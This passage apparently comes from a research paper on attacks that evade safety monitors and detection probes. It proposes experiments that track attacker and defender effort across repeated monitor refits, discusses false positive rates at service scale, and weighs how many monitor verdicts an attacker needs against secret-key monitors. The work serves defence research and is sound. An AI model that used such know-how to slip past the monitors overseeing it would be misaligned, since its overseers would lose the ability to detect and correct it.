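None of these studies measures how long the attacker needs to find the next evasion after each refit, which would show whether the effort of repeated rounds is closer to the proportional case or the logarithmic one. An experiment to measure this would have to restart the attack against every refitted probe, with the same target for attack success and the same false positive rate, and record both the attacker's and the defender's effort.

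Researchers could estimate a defence-cost exponent for a single round by applying the design behind Howe and colleagues' 2% curves to several versions of one probe. The versions would differ in the number of training examples or the number of layers they read, and researchers would adapt the attack to each one. Derya and Sunar's setup could provide such data if they varied the detector and continued the search well beyond 600 steps. The test would also have to use a false positive rate that a large service can tolerate. At 1%, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would flag 100,000 of them.

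For secret keys, the most useful budget to vary is the number of verdicts the attacker sees from the real monitor. If evasion rises noticeably after ten verdicts, a provider that blocks replies would need to change keys constantly. If the rise takes a million verdicts, occasional changes might be enough. Each change takes about 4 GPU-hours for a model as small as the one Aremu and colleagues used.
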